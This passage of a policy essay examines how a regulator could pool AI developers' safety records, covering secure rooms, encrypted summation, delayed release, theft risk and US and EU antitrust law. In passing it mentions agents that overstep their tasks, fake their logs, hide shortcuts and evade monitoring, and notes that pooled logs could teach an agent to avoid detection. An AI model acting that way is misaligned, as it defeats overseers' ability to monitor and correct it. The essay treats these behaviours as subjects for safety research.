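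Staff at the secure room would have to withhold any table that revealed one company's figure to another, so researchers might learn more than they could publish. Researchers would also remember what they had read, and one could take a job at a developer six months later. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, because training secrets go out of date quickly, but it would put off some of the best candidates.

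Other scientists could replicate the work only if the regulator gave them access and had kept the same records. To make replication routine, the regulator could pay a second team to repeat each analysis before publication. The original team could also publish its code with invented data, so outsiders could check the method but not the result.

### Adding figures that nobody can see

Cryptography can produce a total without anyone seeing the figures behind it. In a simple version, V splits its 60 into five random-looking numbers with that sum, such as 812, −340, 95, −611 and 104. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other developers, which do the same with their own figures. Each developer adds up the five numbers it now holds and announces the result. The five results add up to the overall total of 100, but no developer has seen another's count. Real systems choose the numbers so that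 nobody can learn anything about the original figure from any four of the five.

This method can stop the regulator or a thief from seeing the companies' figures, but it doesn't protect the published result. W can still subtract 25 from 100, so the problem of having only five companies remains.

Confidential computing is a related approach in which a chip processes data in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't inspect. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, security and policy ranked it fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. The ranking was about protecting model weights, code and data, but the same hardware could run a program that classified all five developers' logs without anyone reading them.

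Hidden inputs are hard to check for mistakes. If companies V and W count repeated faults differently, the calculation will still add their figures. A company could also enter a false number. To discourage this, each developer could deposit a hash of its records, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later check the records against the hash.

Researchers could repeat the same sum if the companies had kept their inputs, but a new question would require every company's cooperation again. Encrypted computation therefore works well for producing a few agreed counts every quarter, but poorly for finding out why agents overstep, because that requires people to read the logs and change their questions as they go.

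### Waiting until the secrets are old

Delayed release works for secrets that lose their value over time. Under the 1978 pesticide law, companies received ten years' exclusive use of their data on some new ingredients. For 15 years after most other data was first submitted, later applicants had to offer to pay for using it. AI records would need a much shorter period, probably two years for most training methods.

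Some records would remain sensitive for longer, because a way of evading monitoring might still work on new models and people can sue over events from years ago. The regulator would have to review records before releasing them and keep some closed. Lawmakers should also set the release date before companies submit anything, because under the Monsanto decision the government could owe compensation if it promised secrecy and later opened the files.

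Once the regulator releases the records, anyone can replicate the study in full, which neither a secure room nor encryption allows. Until then, developers would have to act on findings that outsiders could not check, and an error could affect several generations of models before anyone found it.

### Publishing causes in place of company rates

A regulator could publish what makes agents misbehave without publishing how often each company's agents do so. Suppose researchers find that, averaged across the five developers, agents overstep twice as often on tasks that have no solution. Developers could act on this at once, and W could not use it to work out how many incidents V had reported. New York's annual report may include any information its office considers relevant to safety, which would cover such a finding.

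The approach protects companies less well when the cause is a training method. If only V uses the method, any result about it is about V, and publishing that result may reveal to rivals that V uses the method.

Readers would also want to know whether a single company was responsible for the average. Researchers normally check this by repeating the analysis without each company in turn, but publishing all the resulting averages would expose every company's result. Suppose the average ratio is 2.0 for all five developers and 1.75 without V. V's ratio must then be 5 × 2.0 − 4 × 1.75 = 3.0. The regulator could publish only the lowest of the five averages, without naming the company left out. If the lowest were 1.75, readers would know that the effect did not depend on one developer, though they could work out that some developer had a ratio of 3.0. They still couldn't reanalyse the data or test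 another explanation.

The study of accidental break-ins would lose little of value if it published only the causes and let a second team check them in a secure room. Research on failed safety methods would lose more this way, because other developers need to know exactly what a company tried. Releasing the full experiments after a delay would be more useful for that research.

### If someone steals the pool

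A central store would make theft both more likely and more serious. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance every year of having its records stolen, and the regulator's store is equally secure. Each company's records can now be stolen from two places, so the yearly chance rises from 2% to about 4%. There is also a 2% chance each year that one thief takes all five companies' records, which would previously have required five separate thefts.

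The people whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. They ranked trusted systems for sharing threat information, incident reports and security lessons second. This suggests that people who worry about theft can still think sharing is worth the risk, at least for security information. Gekker and colleagues did not ask them about pooling training records, which a rival country might want more.

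After the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator would also have to plan for AI agents trying to steal its records. The logs would include examples of successful attacks and of behaviour that monitors had missed, so an agent could use them to learn how to avoid detection.

Knowledge can also spread without theft. A study of why agents give up on tasks may reveal how a company trains them to persist, and rivals could use that to build more capable models. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the redactions it imposed on METR. Somebody should check drafts for such details, but if the companies did it, they could also remove bad news. An independent reviewer could be given the power to remove the description of a method while leaving the result in place.

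The simplest way to protect company secrets is for the regulator to hold less data. It doesn't need model weights for any of these studies, and it rarely needs to keep complete logs. Developers could store the logs themselves and send the regulator coded entries, with a hash of each log to reveal later changes. Researchers would request the original logs only for a sample of events and read them in a secure room.

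This leaves each company in charge of the evidence about its own models. A hash can reveal that a log was altered but can't restore a deleted one, so the law would have to require companies to keep the logs and penalise those that didn't. Five years, the period for which California and New York make companies keep unredacted documents, would be reasonable. The European Commission could then delete its own copies, as Article 78 requires, and a later team could still ask the developers for the originals.

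## Antitrust law and the sharing of safety records

US antitrust law hardly restricts a regulator that collects safety records from competing developers, because a company that obeys a reporting law isn't making an agreement with its rivals. The law matters more when developers discuss the records with each other or decide together how to respond to a finding. Even then, courts would probably allow most exchanges of purely technical safety information. An agreement to slow down AI development carries much more legal risk, and most of the public argument about antitrust since September 2026 has been about such agreements.

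### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff therefore has to prove there was an agreement. A company that decides by itself to publish its failures or delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn these agreements without considering any benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The defendants can answer with a benefit, and the plaintiff can then argue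 that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it.

Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, what they last charged or quoted a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation because the 18 companies supplied about 90% of the market in the south-eastern US, their boxes were much alike, and the exchange kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

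In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), makers of plasterboard phoned each other to check the prices they were offering. They said this was to comply with a law on price discrimination, which let a seller cut its price for one customer to match a competitor's offer. The Supreme Court did not accept this as a general excuse. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's duty to report an incident to a regulator wouldn't excuse it for phoning a rival to compare reports first. The Court also held that exchanging information isn't illegal per se, because it can make a market more competitive, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most in judging its effect.

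*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) concerned 14 oil companies that shared salary data with the help of a consultant. A federal appeals court allowed an employee's lawsuit to proceed. The court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether they were public. The companies had also met to discuss the figures, which made it easier to infer that they used the data to hold down pay.

The AI industry's structure weakens developers' antitrust position, since five leading companies can coordinate more easily than 18. But a White House economic adviser quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) called it a blessing to have "at least five frontier AI labs".

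The nature of the information favours the developers. The log of a failed experiment from last year contains no prices, and AI models differ from each other much more than cardboard boxes do. But companies also compete on safety, and sharing safety records could weaken that competition. If five developers learn from each other that all their agents overstep at about the same rate, none of them has to worry that customers will leave for a safer rival, so each may spend less on fixing the problem. If customers could see the rates too, a company that lowered its rate could win customers.

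In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The programme had looked like the kind of cooperation a government would want to encourage. The companies settled without a trial.

### The European counterpart

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the aim or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice can exist without a contract. If a company receives a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market without objecting, the EU's courts presume that it took the plans into account. Article 101(3) exempts an arrangement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and doesn't eliminate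 competition.

*Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) applies these rules to cooperation between AI developers and suggests ways to reduce the conflicts it finds. A separate EU regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The five leading developers would have to rely on Article 101(3) instead.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission objected to only some of their technical cooperation. An AI equivalent would be for developers to share their monitoring methods, which Article 101(3) could well allow, and then agree that none would monitor its agents more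 closely than the law demands.

### Reports to a regulator

A developer that sends an incident report to Cal OES or the AI Office is acting alone. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), after the city had capped rents. The landlords all obeyed the same limit, but the Court found no agreement between them because the city had imposed it.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this principle to a law that would require developers to stop work on dangerous models. He writes that complying with such a law is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". Reporting is even easier to defend, because a report doesn't limit what anyone can develop or sell.

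Voluntarily giving records to CAISI raises no problem under Section 1 either, if each company decides on its own. But companies could reach an agreement about what to leave out. If lawyers from all five developers met and settled on a narrow reading of California's deception trigger, so that none of them would report an agent that faked its logs, each company would have promised its rivals not to be more open than they are, and no reporting law requires such a promise.

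The companies could lawfully ask California to narrow the trigger, even as a group, because antitrust law generally allows lobbying. They could also ask a regulator to define what counts as one incident. If the regulator writes the definitions and the form, the companies have less reason to discuss with each other how to fill it in.

### Findings sent back to developers

Developers that read a regulator's published findings haven't agreed to anything by doing so, but publication can reduce competition even when no one breaks the law. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices charged by ready-mixed concrete suppliers, to help buyers get better deals. Within a year average prices had risen by 15% to 20%, probably because suppliers could now see when a rival offered a discount, which made discounting less attractive.

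Rates of misbehaviour are unlikely to have that effect on prices. Release dates, computing budgets or the capabilities of unreleased models might, so a regulator should remove them from anything it sends back.

Developers are more likely to make an agreement when they meet to discuss the findings. Suppose a regulator discovers that a popular training method doubles the rate of deception, and invites the five developers to discuss it. Each developer can decide on its own to abandon the method. But if they promise each other to abandon it, or to hold back their next models until all of them have done so, they have made an agreement that a court could examine.

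An official's presence would not protect the developers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices by buying surplus supplies argued that government officials knew about the programme. The Supreme Court replied that officials' knowledge or approval gave no immunity when Congress had not authorised the conduct.

A regulator can avoid most of this risk by publishing the finding to everyone at once and asking each company separately what it will do. If all the developers need to act together, the regulator should issue a binding rule where it has the power.

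### Direct talks between developers

Felstead thinks that AI developers are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by sharing incident reports or testing each other's models, and that a court would probably uphold most such cooperation under the rule of reason. This seems right for old, technical records. The risk comes mainly from commercial information in the same files.

| Record | Commercial information it might contain | A safer version to share |
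| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | The existence and abilities of an unreleased model | What the agent did and why, with the model's name removed |
| Internal-deployment record | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Number of runs, confirmed violations and detection rate |
| Training-run anomaly | Computing power and plans for the next model | Size and dates of the error, and the change in behaviour |
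| Safety-team finding | Which methods future products will use | Completed experiments, with no discussion of plans |

If someone challenged a shared register of failed safety methods, the developers could argue that it stopped them from wasting money on the same failures and helped them build more reliable products, which are benefits that courts accept. The plaintiff might reply that the developers could have sent the results to an independent body that removed the commercial details. Developers that did this from the start would be in a stronger legal position.

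The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 (NCRPA) already gives competing developers some protection, because it requires courts to judge contractual joint research ventures under the rule of reason. As Felstead explains, the Act covers the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", which describes a pooled study quite well. It doesn't cover restrictions on output, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably need.

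The Act also reduces what a company could lose in an antitrust suit. A successful plaintiff normally receives three times the actual damage. If a court found that a collaboration had cost 50 million subscribers $2 each, the companies would owe $300 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them. Companies that had notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the joint venture would owe only the actual damage of $100 million.

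Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act often doesn't help with AI security, because researchers need to warn each other quickly and can't wait for a contract. That objection is reasonable for urgent warnings, but the Act is well suited to a study of failed experiments from several years, which takes months to plan and needs a written agreement on definitions anyway.

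Antitrust concerns have prevented some cooperation between AI developers, according to testimony cited by Just Security from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said that these concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Lawfare suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also have limited their 2025 tests to released models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. This evidence is weaker, because companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from each other.

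To stop distillation, companies might want to cut off the same customers or jointly restrict the release of their models. Either step would carry much more antitrust risk than exchanging records of past failures for alignment research. Meserole's testimony shows that lawyers' caution has stopped some conversations, but not that an exchange of safety records would be unlawful.

### Why a private intermediary gives no immunity

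Developers can't escape antitrust law by sending their records through another company. Agri Stats, a data firm, collected detailed figures from competing meat processors and sold those processors reports on the industry. The Justice Department sued it in 2023 under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to the complaint, the participating processors accounted for more than 90% of US sales of broiler chickens, and the reports covered prices, costs and output. Agri Stats left out the companies' names, but the department alleged that processors could often work out whose figures they were reading. The firm didn't offer the same reports to the supermarkets and restaurants that bought the meat.

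A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024, and the parties settled in 2026. The settlement doesn't establish that the reports were illegal, but the case shows that an intermediary can itself be sued and that removing names gives little protection in a concentrated industry.

A nonprofit such as METR could pool safety records with much less antitrust risk, because it would collect technical data instead of prices and could publish its results for customers and smaller developers as well as the participating companies. The risk would grow if only the five developers received the results, or if the results covered their plans.

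Unlike Agri Stats, a regulator collects the records under a law and isn't selling a service to the companies. If it hires a contractor to analyse them, the contractor should report to the regulator and send nothing directly to the developers.

### Missing guidance

Until 2023, companies had official rules of thumb for sharing data with competitors. In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce federal antitrust law, said they would not normally challenge certain surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, and the companies' data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. Other industries adopted the same test. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July.

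Five AI developers would only just reach the minimum number, and their figures could easily exceed the 25% limit on any one company's share. This would happen if, for example, one company reported 60 of the industry's 100 incidents.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. One of the guidelines' "safety zones" covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises the withdrawal for removing important safe harbours. Felstead points out, however, that these zones would probably not have helped the leading AI developers. If all five took part in a study, three comparable outsiders would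 be hard to find. The developers mainly lost a general assurance about how the agencies would approach a collaboration.

The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, was among several organisations that urged them to address AI safety. The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about safety testing and standards.

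Officials have sounded willing to help but wary of collusion. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in March that businesses need "clear, stable guidance" (Eichelberger, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, 2026). In April he said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Just Security noted in the summer that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks, and antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November.

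### The dispute over slowing down

In his essay of 12 September on slowing AI development, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day Lehane spoke of OpenAI's joint safety work with its rivals.

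On 18 September, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI) filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowered the value of paid subscriptions. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

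The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

A court can infer an agreement from public statements, but endorsing a proposal is less than promising to carry it out. The plaintiffs will probably need to show what the companies committed to do. The plaintiffs have said they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

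Federal officials have responded skeptically to the companies' request for protection. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

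These objections concern an agreement to slow down, which is legally very different from sharing safety records. A coordinated pause limits what companies develop and sell, so a court might treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would struggle to defend it on safety grounds. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an association that had banned its members from competitive bidding argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

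Developers that share records of failures can defend the practice without arguing that competition is dangerous. They can say that customers will get better products and that each company remains free to develop whatever it likes.

In practice, sharing safety records and coordinating a slowdown can still overlap. The *Buist* complaint uses Lehane's remark about safety work as evidence of a slowdown agreement, although his reported comments don't mention limiting output. If the companies had been exchanging safety records in those weeks, a plaintiff could have cited their meetings as an opportunity to conspire. Developers that want to share records should therefore do so separately from any discussion of pace, using a written agenda and different staff.

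### Does sharing need an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption usually take the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as their model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. According to Just Security, companies remained uncertain because the announcement could not protect them from private lawsuits or claims under state law. The 2015 Act provided that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange such information for cybersecurity purposes.

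Developers could use this exemption for some incident reports, such as a warning about hidden instructions that let attackers take over an agent, but it wouldn't cover most research on why models deceive people. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods. An extension passed early in 2026 ran only until 30 September of that year, so a company that wanted to rely on the exemption after that date would first have to confirm that Congress had renewed it again.

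In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect information-sharing, assistance and coordinated delays that address any of six risks, including a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee or disable AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

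The record of Google's misapplied penalty would arguably qualify for the exemption in the July bill, because a model that hides its shortcuts is harder to oversee. Other records fit less well, because companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk. A method that makes agents more obedient also makes them easier to sell, so a company that shared its results might struggle to prove that its purpose was exclusively safety. Requiring only a "primary purpose" would help researchers but would also make the exemption easier to abuse.

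The bill would also require companies to have internal controls on how they use the information they receive, and to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop harmful conduct. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely under these conditions, though its contributors helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill.

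Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November opposed an exemption. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several say that courts can already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel, and many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One points to a long history of companies using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another says that a statute could become obsolete as the technology changes, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, but those who think existing law is adequate for that would presumably think it adequate for sharing records too.

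The agencies could publish a safe harbour for exchanges that meet set conditions, such as excluding prices and release plans. A group of developers could also describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Singh notes in ProMarket that the department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate. A letter doesn't rule out later enforcement, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But for a planned study of failed methods, a letter combined with notification under the NCRPA would remove much of the risk without a new law.

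Critics mainly fear that an exemption would entrench the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Singh raises a related concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model so they could fix security flaws. Members could secure their products before smaller rivals could, and it was unclear how Anthropic had chosen them.

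If five developers shared records of their failed safety methods only with each other, a new company would have to pay to repeat every failure. The five might also turn their shared practices into a standard that the new company couldn't afford to meet. This is a strong argument against a private sharing arrangement. It also favours a regulator's pool, provided the regulator publishes its findings for everyone and lets smaller companies contribute. If a finding would reveal a trade secret, the regulator could release it to every company after the same delay.

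Antitrust law is therefore a poor reason to delay pooling by a regulator, which can collect the records, study them and publish the results without any exemption. It mainly affects what the developers do next. Each can act on a published finding, but if they want to agree with each other to do so, they should first get legal advice or ask the regulator to make it a rule. The case for new guidance is strongest for urgent warnings between companies. An engineer who discovers that a rival's agents are attacking a shared supplier should be able to give a warning without waiting for a lawyer.
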